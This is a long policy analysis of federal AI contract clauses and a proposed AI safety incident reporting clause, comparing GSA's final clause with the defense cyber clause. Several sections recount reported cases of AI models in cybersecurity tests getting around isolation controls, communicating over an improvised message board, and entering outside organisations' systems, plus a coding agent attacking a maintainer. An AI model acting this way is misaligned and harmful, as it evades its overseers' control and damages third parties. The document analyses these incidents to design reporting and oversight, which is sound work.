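Will presents this as stricter than the June draft, which required only "due diligence." That may be right, but Wiley describes the duty as best efforts to *conduct* due diligence. Taken literally, that would be weaker, because the June draft required the contractor to investigate its suppliers and the contractor now only has to try hard to do so. It will probably take a dispute to settle which reading is correct.

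On either reading, the standard is weaker than the one that applied to MORSECORP, which had to "require and ensure" that its email host met the government's terms. An integrator that pressed a platform for details of its safeguards, got vague answers and kept the correspondence might satisfy GSA, but it would not have satisfied the defense clause's cloud paragraph.

The contractor shows that it has complied through flowdowns, records of its due diligence, and attestations, which are signed statements from subcontractors that they have implemented the requirements. Under the June draft, PilieroMazza explained, a contractor could either flow down the requirements or collect attestations. Wiley's summary of the final clause lists both, along with the records, and treats flowdown as mandatory for subcontractors that meet the two conditions, so an attestation alone may no longer be enough.

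If the platform attests in November that it has safeguards in place, the integrator has evidence about November but no promise that the platform will notify it when a safeguard fails in March. A platform that accepts the clause itself has made that promise. Large cloud companies would presumably rather sign one statement a year and send it to every customer, much as they use FedRAMP certificates now.

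The integrator also depends on the platform to learn about changes. If each company's seven days begin when that company identifies a change, the platform could take a week to tell the integrator, which could take another week to tell the agency. But the platform's standard terms of service can't override the clause in the government's contract, because GSA gave the clause precedence over conflicting commercial terms.

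### Open models

Many companies publish models that anyone can download. An integrator can run one on its own servers without contacting the developer, so there may be nobody to accept a flowdown clause. The PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, told GSA in August that the June draft's obligations for the developers of such models were unworkable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, and that the possible exclusion of open-source AI was one of the main complaints.

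GSA responded by defining three kinds of openness:

- A fully open model has its architecture, weights, code and training data available for public inspection.
- An open-weight model has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An open-LLM component is a piece of open-source software used in a language model system.

Contractors must pass down the clause's rules on foreign origin, ownership and control for open-weight models, but not for fully open models or open-source components. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can check a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, but can't do so when only the weights are public. Few developers of powerful models publish their training data, though, so the exemption probably helps fewer contractors than it seems to.

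The exemption covers foreign control but not reporting. Even so, an open-weight developer that only posts its model online probably owes no reports, because it doesn't handle the agency's data. The integrator, which runs its own copy, would have to report any changes it made, but new flaws can be discovered in a model that hasn't changed. If the developer found a year later that the model wrote insecure code in certain situations, the integrator would learn this only if the developer published the finding and someone at the integrator was still following news about the model.

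### Should obligations follow the data or the developer?

In a comment that Will quotes, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely agreed in the end. Nvidia publishes its own models and would have gained from the change, but its argument is good for most of the clause's requirements. A developer that never receives an agency's files can't leak them, train on them or forget to delete them, so making it promise not to would add paperwork without protecting anything.

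GSA's June draft is the best statement of the other position because it tied each company's duties to what that company did. The developer trains the model, builds many of its safeguards, and is usually the first to learn that a new version behaves worse. A company that hosts the model may handle every document the agency uploads and still know very little about why the model answers as it does. The developer is therefore often the right company for the government to ask about weakened safeguards.

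The two positions are easier to reconcile than the comments suggest, because they concern different duties. Rules on storing and deleting data can apply to the companies that handle the data, while a duty to report changes in a model's behavior can apply to the model's developer. GSA based both duties on whether a company handles government data. Its seven-day notice requirement therefore binds the integrator and the platform but not a developer that doesn't handle government data, even though the integrator and the platform may have to wait for that developer to tell them what changed.

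Following the data isn't simple either. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) called the test of whether a model "processed" government data ambiguous and too broad. The final text raises another hard question by adding "government usage context," which covers records that exist because an agency used the model and that expose the agency's nonpublic activities or priorities. This is close to what Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University proposed at the July session, which was to protect information that reveals how the government operates, even if no single record reveals it.

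The developer might receive usage statistics from the platform showing that the benefits agency has started asking thousands of questions about one kind of fraud. Even without seeing any case files, the developer may then hold information that the clause protects. If that counts as handling government data, the developer could be a subcontractor after all. However, GSA excluded "technical system-level generated information" from its definition of a model's outputs, which suggests that the statistics may not count. A developer that wants to stay outside the clause would be wise to refuse such statistics, although they might help it notice misuse of its model.

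Other critics had different priorities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other civil society groups objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles." An executive order had required these principles, but GSA removed them from most of the final text. Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, welcomed many of the changes but still thought parts of the clause could keep companies out of the government market. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

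### How the two clauses compare

| | Defense clause | Final GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Protect covered defense information and report cyber incidents | Protect government data used with large language models |
| What to report | Cyber incidents that affect covered information, systems holding it or operationally critical support | Material violations of the clause; material changes that weaken safeguards, truthfulness or performance; an outside provider's plan to retire a model |
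| Deadline | 72 hours from discovery | 72 hours for violations; seven calendar days from identifying a change; five business days after a provider's retirement notice |
| Security incidents | Always covered if they meet the definition | In the March and June drafts; unclear in the final text |
| Flowdown | Subcontracts involving covered defense information or operationally critical support | Subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data |
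| Duty to check suppliers | "Require and ensure" that outside cloud providers comply | "Best efforts" to vet and oversee subcontractors |
| Standard commercial products | Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt | Covered if a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Evidence | Copies of affected systems for at least 90 days | Summaries of recorded agent actions; deletion of government data when the contract ends |
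| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2013, reissued by class deviation | Class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow |

GSA's clause defines reportable problems in a way that suits AI better than the defense clause does. It covers a model becoming less truthful, and it doesn't exempt a product just because anyone can buy it. But reports accomplish more under the defense clause, because DC3 uses them to warn other companies. GSA's 72-hour notice goes to a contracting officer, who may manage dozens of contracts and have no training in AI. If the same update weakened assistants at 12 agencies, 12 officials could each receive a notice without learning of the others.

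## What would an AI safety incident clause have to cover?

An AI safety incident clause could keep most of the defense clause's structure: a defined event, a short deadline, a duty to preserve evidence and an office that receives reports. But nearly every definition would change, because the defense clause mainly protects information, while an AI clause would protect the agencies and people that depend on a model.

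| Part | Defense clause | Possible AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Thing protected | Covered defense information and operationally critical support | Agencies and people that depend on a model |
| Triggering event | Cyber incident affecting that information, a system holding it, or that support | Listed events involving a covered model, wherever they happen |
| Discovery | Undefined | Reason to believe that an incident has happened |
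| Deadline | 72 hours, with none for follow-up reports | 72 hours for a short notice, 45 days for a full report |
| Contents | Company, contracts, type of attack, outcome | Model version, behavior, how often it occurs, affected agencies |
| Evidence | Disk images and network traffic, for 90 days after the report | Model versions, settings, logs and test results, for a year |
| Recipient | DC3 | One office that can alert every agency using the model |
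| Limits on use | Government may use the report for any lawful purpose | Safety, security and agency operations only |

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Few governments have written rules that contract drafters could copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 entries on serious incident reporting, and 78 of them record that no rule exists.

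The best-known definitions come from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Both terms have a "serious" version for deaths and comparably grave harm.

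None of these definitions would work in a contract unchanged. An ordinary AI incident can be a copyright violation, so a novelist's complaint about training data might trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline. The definition of a serious incident avoids that problem, but the definitions of both ordinary and serious hazards include any AI-related risk that could lead to an incident. Every developer probably knows that users can sometimes persuade its model to comply with a dangerous request, so a clause that covered all serious hazards would require developers to keep filing reports indefinitely.

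A clause covering only actual harm would be clearer, but warnings would often come too late, as they would under the state laws. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that most policy definitions require harm, while some incident databases also count near misses. The paper left open how to distinguish a near miss from an incident.

A contract can avoid much of this argument by listing a few events that a company must report before anyone is hurt. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from international health rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Its list contains the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper argues that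 early reporting is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Theft of weights fits the last condition well, because the developer may know about the theft but not what the thief does next, while people the thief harms may never learn which model was involved.

A company should also be able to recognize the listed events quickly. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because investigators can rarely determine it at the start.

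Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, and the criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harm that builds up. At one point, users of the Grok image generator were producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. No single image reached the severity threshold, so the images met the criteria only when the researchers assessed them as a group. The test was small, the researchers had designed the criteria themselves, and their aim was to decide when countries should coordinate a response, not when a contractor should file a report. Still, a federal chatbot that gave slightly harmful advice to a million people would raise the same difficulty. A clause should treat events with a common cause as one incident, as EU rules for financial companies already do. This would also spare a developer from filing 1,000 reports about one bad update.

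### Stolen weights

The choice of trigger matters as much as the definition. A data-based trigger, like the one in the defense clause, requires a report only when an incident affects government data. A model-based trigger requires a report when an incident involves a model the government uses, wherever the incident occurs. The comparisons below assume that the developer has accepted the clause, since otherwise neither trigger would bind it.

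| Incident | Defense clause as written | Data-based trigger | Model-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights from a research cluster | Only if the cluster or the weights are covered | Only if government data is there too | Yes |
| Agent enters outside systems during a test | Probably not | Only if those systems hold government data | Only if the government uses that model |
| Update weakens a federal chatbot's safeguards | Probably not | Yes, for companies that handle the agency's data | Yes |

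Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights from the developer's research cluster while an agency is using the model. This clearly meets the Department of Defense's definition of a cyber incident, but the developer may not have to report it because the clause is limited in scope.

The weights of a commercial model usually won't be covered defense information, though the weights of a military version trained on controlled data might be. The defense clause therefore might not cover the theft of the commercial model, even though the two models may share most of their weaknesses.

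A model-based trigger would cover the theft of either, as long as the contract defines the model broadly enough. If the agency uses version 5.1 and the intruder took version 5.0, much of what the intruder learns from it will probably also work on 5.1, but a clause that named only version 5.1 would not require the developer to report the theft.

### Agents that enter outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and then systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

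Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test environment had internet access, so the models did not have to break out of it. Anthropic and an outside testing company both thought it was sealed because they had misunderstood each other.

These events fit the defense clause's definition of a cyber incident but probably don't meet its other conditions for reporting. OpenAI said the events had not affected its customers' data or its products, and neither company mentioned any defense information. If one of the organizations the models entered had been a defense contractor, it might have had its own duty to report. But the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported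 them. A data-based trigger would have missed these events for the same reasons.

A trigger based on the models agencies use would have only partly worked. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity at Hugging Face. The trigger would have covered that incident only if an agency was using GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Two of Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, while the third involved an internal test model. Even if agencies used both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to report only two of three similar incidents.

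To close this gap, the clause would have to cover comparable models that a developer is still testing. Incidents involving these models matter to an agency because its next model will probably come from the same training methods, test environments and security staff. Companies could reasonably object that the government would be demanding reports about products it hasn't bought.

The clause should also cover cases where a model enters a system when neither the model's operator nor the system's owner intended it to, whether or not the model "escaped." In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. The model hadn't escaped, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. This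 wording would exclude criminals' deliberate use of models to hack, which is a serious problem but could overwhelm the receiving office with reports.

### A weakened chatbot

In the benefits agency example, suppose the platform installs an update and the caseworkers' AI assistant starts helping with dangerous requests it used to refuse.

The defense clause might cover this only if read very literally, because someone acted through a network and the action had an adverse effect on a system. That reading would make every faulty software patch a cyber incident, which the Department of Defense surely didn't intend. The assistant would also have to run on a system covered by the clause, and a benefits agency's contract wouldn't contain the clause.

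A data-based trigger works better here than in the other two cases because the assistant handles the agency's files. But like GSA's seven-day notice, it doesn't bind a developer that never handles those files. A model-based trigger would also bind the developer, which probably has the best tests for measuring how much the safeguards have weakened.

Neither trigger helps when nobody knows which model was responsible. In one of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The agent's operator and underlying model remained unidentified.

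### When has a developer discovered something?

The defense clause does not define discovery, and that gap would matter even more for AI. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident contains at least four moments that could count as discovery. No federal contract clause is known to have required a report of the incident, but the table shows when one would have been due under a 72-hour deadline starting from each moment.

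| Possible discovery | Deadline | OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | About the end of May | About seven weeks late |
| July 5: staff open a security incident after an outage | July 8 | 13 days late |
| July 19: a security alert leads to an investigation | July 22 | On time |
| July 20: investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face | July 23 | On time |

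Either of the earlier deadlines would have passed before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But the people who handled the July 5 incident didn't realize the agents' messages were significant. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported on August 10 that staff had not noticed the behavior for weeks. OpenAI's fuller account, 16 days later, showed that one team had seen part of it in May.

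A clause could treat a company as knowing what any of its safety, security or testing staff know, not only what its senior managers know. This would give companies a strong reason to pass warnings upward. It could also put a company past its reporting deadline because one engineer failed to recognize what an odd log entry meant, so the standard should be what a reasonable person in that job would have believed.

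Some problems show up only across many observations. OpenAI found only in retrospect that the rates of cheating and unauthorized communication had risen during a training run. Suppose the developer of the benefits assistant's model sends 1,000 dangerous requests to each of two versions, and the old version helps with 10 and the new one with 16. If the two were equally safe, chance would make the new version look at least that much worse about one time in seven, so an honest engineer might see no problem. If the developer sent 10,000 requests to each and got 100 and 160 harmful answers, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 tries. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, but a company can delay discovering the change by running small tests.

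Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a normal rate of harm and requiring a report when the rate changes abnormally. In a contract, the agency and the developer could agree in advance on a set of test requests, how many times to run them, and the increase that counts as an incident. Developers might train their models to do well on the agreed test, so the agency would have to change the requests from time to time. Gomez and colleagues also warn that reliable baselines need far more data than anyone has now, and that without common definitions each developer will set its own.

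People outside the developer will discover many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A caseworker may notice that the assistant has changed before the developer does. A credible complaint from an agency, an outside tester or a victim should therefore start the reporting period, perhaps after a day or two to check it.

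One company's report can also lead another to discover its own incidents. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that day found records suggesting that a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the three organizations on Monday, July 27. A 72-hour deadline counted from the first suspicious records would have passed on Sunday, so even a company that responded quickly could easily have missed it.

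### What evidence to keep

To explain why a model behaved dangerously, investigators need the exact version of the model, its instructions and filters, the tools it could use, and a log of its actions. A disk image can show what an intruder did to a computer, but it may not explain a model's behavior. Investigators also need to run the model repeatedly, because it may misbehave on only a few attempts in a thousand.

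The setup around the model can greatly affect its behavior. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An investigator who had the right weights but the wrong setup might conclude that the model was harmless. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organizational records, such as those of known risks, approvals and changes made after release, because a bad decision may have caused the incident.

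The defense clause's 90-day rule doesn't require companies to keep records before anyone suspects a problem. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. If it had routinely deleted records after 90 days, those from before April 24 would have been gone when the review began. An AI clause should require companies to keep test logs routinely, perhaps for a year.

Conversations with an agency's users are harder to keep because they can contain personal information, and GSA's clause requires contractors to delete government data when the contract ends. The agency could set a normal deletion period for these conversations and have it stop as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

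Investigators should normally examine the model on the developer's own systems. Defense contractors send the government copies of disks, but sending it a copy of a model's weights would give thieves another place to steal them from. Anthropic was discussing a similar arrangement, under which METR, an independent evaluation group, would get all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models.

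### Who receives the report, and what they may do with it

The receiving office would need staff who can interpret test results. It would also need an up-to-date list of which agencies use which models. The developer often can't supply this list because a platform or an integrator made the sale. If agencies registered the models they use with the office, one notice about a faulty update could reach every agency using that model.

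An AI incident report could reveal trade secrets about an unreleased model or give an attacker instructions. OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and a report that circulated before those companies fixed the flaws could have led to new break-ins. The early notice should leave out details that would let someone repeat the incident, and the office should share those details only with people who need them to fix the problem.

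An AI clause could permit fewer uses of a report than the defense rules do, and could write protection for reporting companies into the contract itself. But a contract probably can't stop Congress or a court from demanding the report, so companies that want firmer protection would need a statute.

### A two-stage report

The first account of an incident can change considerably (OpenAI, 2026). On July 21, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model." A week later, it said it had never intended to release the second model. An agency waiting for OpenAI's next product would have wanted to know that immediately. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had used accounts on four other services. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also published a first notice, followed it with a technical reconstruction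 on July 27, and later corrected the stated length of the intrusion.

Both companies were right to publish before they knew everything. If a clause penalized honest mistakes in the early notice, companies would wait to report until their lawyers were certain.

| | Early notice, 72 hours | Full report, 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, whether any agency uses it | All affected versions and products |
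| Event | One paragraph, with "unknown" allowed | Timeline, including when it began and who first noticed signs |
| Current risk | Whether it is continuing, and whether agencies should restrict use | How the company stopped it and what danger remains |
| Evidence | Confirmation that the company is preserving it | Test results, number of runs reviewed, steps to reproduce the behavior |
| Cause | Not required | Best explanation, and what would change it |

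OpenAI published its full technical report 38 days after the July 19 alert, so 45 days should be enough for most incidents. A company that finds an important mistake in its early notice should correct it at once rather than wait for the full report.

The OECD has already worked out much of the form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) cuts a list of 88 possible items to 29 and makes seven mandatory, including a description of the incident, its severity and the type of harm. The model's name and version, the date of the first known occurrence and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. Leaving them optional makes sense for a form that any member of the public might use, but a developer should have to provide all three in its full report, and the name and version within 72 hours. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes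 combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens, which could reveal incidents that a developer missed or hid.

### A sample clause

The following wording is an illustration, not a text that any agency has proposed.

> **AI safety incident reporting (illustration)**
>
> (a) "Covered model" means a model named in this contract, its other versions, and any comparably capable model its developer is testing.
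>
> (b) "AI safety incident" means:
>
> (1) theft of a covered model's weights;
>
> (2) a covered model entering a system that neither its operator nor the system's owner intended it to enter;
>
> (3) a material weakening of a covered model's safeguards;
>
> (4) meaningful help from a covered model in making a weapon of mass destruction; or
>
> (5) death, serious injury or serious damage to which a covered model contributed.
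>
> (c) The Contractor shall notify the Designated Office within 72 hours of having reason to believe that an AI safety incident occurred anywhere, and shall submit a full report within 45 days.
>
> (d) The Contractor shall keep affected model versions, logs and test results for one year.
>
> (e) The Government shall use reports only to protect safety, security and agency operations. A report is not, by itself, evidence of breach.
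>
> (f) The Contractor shall include this clause in agreements with suppliers of covered models.

The phrase "comparably capable" would be the first to cause problems, because there is no agreed way to compare models. OpenAI's research model would probably have qualified, since the company described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A smaller model trained only to find security flaws might not qualify, although it could be more dangerous.

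"Material weakening" is nearly as vague, and a company under pressure will tend to call a change immaterial. An attachment with an agreed test and threshold would help. "Contributed," by contrast, could cover too much. If a doctor used a model to summarize a patient's notes and the patient later died, the developer might have to report the death even if the summary was only a small part of what went wrong. "Reason to believe" leaves unclear whose belief counts. Under paragraph (e), a prosecutor could describe almost any case against a developer as protecting safety.

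The sample also does not require companies to monitor their models, so a company that never checks them would have little to report. The defense clause at least requires contractors to meet a security standard as well as report incidents. OpenAI had monitoring tools but did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. It estimates that the system it was using by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models broke in.

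Paragraph (f) may be the weakest of all, because it works only if the developer agrees to it.

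## Would the duty reach model developers, and would they comply?

A reporting clause that contractors pass down to their subcontractors would often miss the model developer, which can supply a federal agency without handling the agency's data or signing a subcontract. Large developers would probably accept a narrow reporting duty if the government asked them directly, but they have little reason to accept one from an integrator they may never have heard of.

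Suppose the integrator that built the benefits agency's assistant buys access to the model from a reseller. The reseller buys it from a cloud platform, which runs the model on its own servers under a license from the developer. Four agreements connect the agency to the developer, and the agency has signed only the one with the integrator.

If the developer's security staff discovered that an intruder had copied the model's weights, the agency would want to know so that it could watch for an attack on the assistant or switch to another model.

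### Why a data-based clause misses the developer

The developer falls outside GSA's final clause because the caseworkers' questions reach only the platform. It probably isn't a subcontractor in the ordinary sense either, because it licensed the model to the platform for use by thousands of customers, not for this contract.

Read literally, GSA's definition of a subcontractor could exclude the platform because it sells through a reseller. The definition requires a company both to handle government data and to supply the prime contractor or another subcontractor, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A reseller that only handles licenses and invoices doesn't qualify. The platform does handle the agency's data, but its customer is the reseller, which is neither the prime contractor nor a subcontractor. A court would probably decide that the platform really serves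 the integrator, but someone still has to get the platform to accept the clause, and the integrator has no agreement with the platform.

GSA's March draft would have made the prime contractor responsible for any company that directly or indirectly provided the AI system, whether or not it was a subcontractor, as Jenner & Block noted. The agency could then have blamed the contractor for the developer's failure to report. But the draft couldn't have forced the developer to tell anyone about a theft, and the contractor couldn't have reported the theft without knowing about it.

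### Four ways to get the report

| | Notice up each tier | Direct reports to the government | Reports by the platform | Agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Each company that accepted the clause | Each company that accepted the clause | The platform | The developer |
| Who learns what | Each company learns what its supplier chooses to pass on | The government gets the full report, and companies higher up get a number | The government learns what the platform can see | The government gets the full report |
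| Where delay enters | At every tier | In finding the agencies that use the model | In waiting for the developer to tell the platform | In finding the agencies that use the model |
| Who can enforce | Each company against its own supplier | Each company against its own supplier, and the government if the agreements allow it | The agency through the integrator, or FedRAMP | The government |

Passing notice up the chain is the slowest method. Suppose each company has 72 hours from when it learns of the theft to notify the next. If the developer learns of it on a Monday, the platform could hear on Thursday, the reseller on Sunday, the integrator on the following Wednesday and the agency on that Saturday, 12 days after the developer, even if every company met its deadline. With GSA's seven-day period for change notices, it could take 28 days. To get notice to the agency within 72 hours, each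 of the four companies would need a deadline of no more than 18 hours.

The duty also reaches the developer only if every agreement in the chain contains the clause. If each of the three private agreements had a 90 percent chance of containing it, the developer would have a duty to report only about 73 percent of the time. Even a developer with that duty might disclose very little, because the platform may sell competing models of its own. Integrators already have trouble learning about ordinary updates. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that a prime contractor often won't know that a model has changed unless the vendor publishes release notes.

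Direct reporting, as in the defense clause, fixes the speed and confidentiality problems. The developer would report to a government office by Thursday morning without giving its competitors the details. But the duty still has to reach the developer through the same agreements, so the developer has no duty to report if any one of them omits it. The developer also may not know that the benefits agency uses its model, in which case it couldn't tell the office whom to warn.

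The platform knows its customers, or at least the resellers that serve them. It handles government data, so GSA's approach reaches it more easily. It can report a break-in at its own service or a filter it loosened, but it can't see into the developer's research cluster. If the thief later attacked the assistant, the platform might notice odd requests without knowing that anyone had stolen the model.

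The platform could require notice from the developer in its license, and a large platform has the bargaining power to get it. But platforms won't want to be responsible for what developers do. Will reported that Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own software, called it "irrational and contrary to established procurement law" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of a third party's AI.

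Under a separate agreement, the developer would promise the government directly to report incidents, whichever company sells the model. GSA already makes direct deals with technology suppliers through its OneGov program. In October 2026 it made its first such deal with a small business, (US)AI, which will offer discounts until September 30, 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). GSA could use the same program for a reporting agreement.

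The Coalition proposed something similar. It asked GSA to negotiate terms with the leading model companies and publish a list of accepted ones, so that each contractor would not have to negotiate for itself. A list would also help the government, because the developer would sign once and the missing links between it and the agency would no longer matter.

A signed attestation would be easier to get but wouldn't require the developer to report a later theft. The Coalition also said major providers don't give customers a separate attestation for each contract.

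The government should probably use the developer agreement for incidents inside the developer and platform reports for incidents on the platform. It could then reserve company-to-company notices for practical matters, such as how the integrator should adjust the assistant.

### What an agency may require by contract

An agency has wide freedom to set a contract's terms because a company that dislikes them can decline the business. But procurement statutes allow a restrictive term only as far as the agency needs it or another law authorizes it, and a prospective bidder can challenge a term that goes further. For commercial products, a 1994 law directs agencies to use, as far as practicable, only clauses that carry out a law or executive order or match standard commercial practice.

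According to Will, Palantir relied on both kinds of limit when it asked GSA to withdraw its rule. Palantir argued that GSA had no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule, and that the clause conflicted with customary practice in the commercial AI market. GSA's deviation partly avoids the first argument because it covers only GSA's own procurements. That argument may return when GSA begins formal rulemaking.

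The closest recent test of these limits concerned vaccines. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a law that lets the president set policies for economical and efficient procurement. Several federal appeals courts ruled against the requirement, reasoning that this power probably did not extend to a public health measure. An AI reporting duty is easier to defend because it concerns the product the agency is buying. How easily depends on the incident:

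- Weakened safeguards in the model that the agency uses are plainly its concern.
- Theft of that model's weights is nearly as close, because the thief can use them to plan an attack on the agency.
- An incident involving an unreleased model has a weaker connection. The agency would have to explain why the incident affects the service it is buying.
- An injury to a private user of an unrelated product would be difficult to justify as a contract matter, however serious it was.

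The sample clause's coverage of any "comparably capable" model in testing is therefore the part most open to legal challenge. An executive order would help with the commercial-practice limit, but the vaccine cases show that it would not resolve every legal objection. Congress could resolve the rest by passing a statute that directs agencies to include the clause, as it directed the Defense Department to require reports of network penetrations.

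Some parts of a reporting system need a statute in any case. A contract can't bind a developer that hasn't signed one, and an agency can't use a contract clause to create its own fines or subpoena powers, or to exempt reports from public records law.

### How far CIRCIA would go

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is the 2022 law behind the pending reporting rule for critical infrastructure. It covers companies based on what they do and how large they are, so a developer wouldn't need a federal contract to be covered. The 2024 proposal included most companies above small-business size in critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. A large developer would probably have qualified. It would have had to report the theft of its model weights to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of discovering it,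 whether or not government data was involved.

But CIRCIA is a law about cyberattacks. Companies would have to report when they become "victims" of incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the more obvious victim was Hugging Face. An update that weakened the benefits assistant would have no cyber victim. CISA would also need a way to find out which agencies used a stolen model.

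The law has also been slow to take effect. President Biden signed it on March 15, 2022, and CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for a final one. CISA held more public meetings in June 2026, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). The final rule went to the White House on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

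The law therefore still requires no reports from private companies, more than four and a half years after it passed. GSA took about seven months to get from its first draft AI clause to a mandatory one. Speed is the best argument for starting with a contract, even if Congress later replaces it.

The final text of the CIRCIA rule is not yet public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it is unclear how much CISA changed in response to comments, many of which asked for a narrower scope. An AI clause shouldn't rely on CIRCIA to cover developers until the text is public.

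### Who has the stronger hand

The Coalition told GSA that major AI providers use standard terms that customers can't negotiate. The law firm Jones Walker agreed that such terms were common but advised contractors to find out which vendors might renegotiate (Ramsden and Loring, 2026, *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*). The benefits agency's integrator probably has no leverage over the developer. The federal government has much more leverage, which was severely tested in 2026.

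Early that year, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic resisted, and the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Ramsden and Loring explained that in June the dispute was still in court and neither side had clearly won. In September Anthropic joined five other companies in signing the White House accord, so the two sides could still reach some agreements.

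In the dispute, the government was willing to give up a leading supplier, and the supplier was willing to risk its federal business. Both facts matter for a reporting clause, but the dispute is weak evidence of how developers would respond to one, because the department wanted control over how it could use the model and a reporting duty would require much less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of serious incidents without a contract requiring them to.

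Developers may be more worried about the terms that come with the reporting duty than about the duty itself. GSA's June draft also said that models could not refuse requests because of a company's "discretionary policies," which raised the same issue as the Anthropic dispute. A developer might reject all the terms, including incident reporting, because of that one. Developers would be more likely to accept a short agreement that dealt only with incidents.

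Companies can also avoid a clause by selling elsewhere. According to Will, some companies that commented on the June draft warned that they might pursue government contracts outside GSA. GSA then narrowed the clause, so their objections evidently had some influence, though GSA also heard from civil society groups and academics. It's too early to know whether any companies will leave.

Open-weight developers have the least to lose if an agency stops using their models, because they may earn nothing from that use. Threatening to end it therefore gives them little reason to report. In July, more than 230 companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter urging the government to protect models that anyone can download. In August, White House officials said they would review only closed models for security risks, at least for now.

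AI developers might accept a reporting duty and still not comply with it. Defense contractors accepted the 72-hour deadline, but about half of their reports were late. AI developers would be easier for the government to monitor because there are so few of them. An office that expected reports from 20 companies could call each one every month, which DC3 could never do with tens of thousands of contractors. Even with monthly calls, though, much of what happens inside a developer would be visible only to its own staff.

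### What critics of a clause would say

One break-in at the platform could already require reports under several rules. GSA's June draft would have added a 72-hour notice, daily updates and a CISA form. The Coalition objected that these requirements overlapped with the defense clause, FedRAMP, agencies' privacy rules and the coming government-wide rule on sensitive information.

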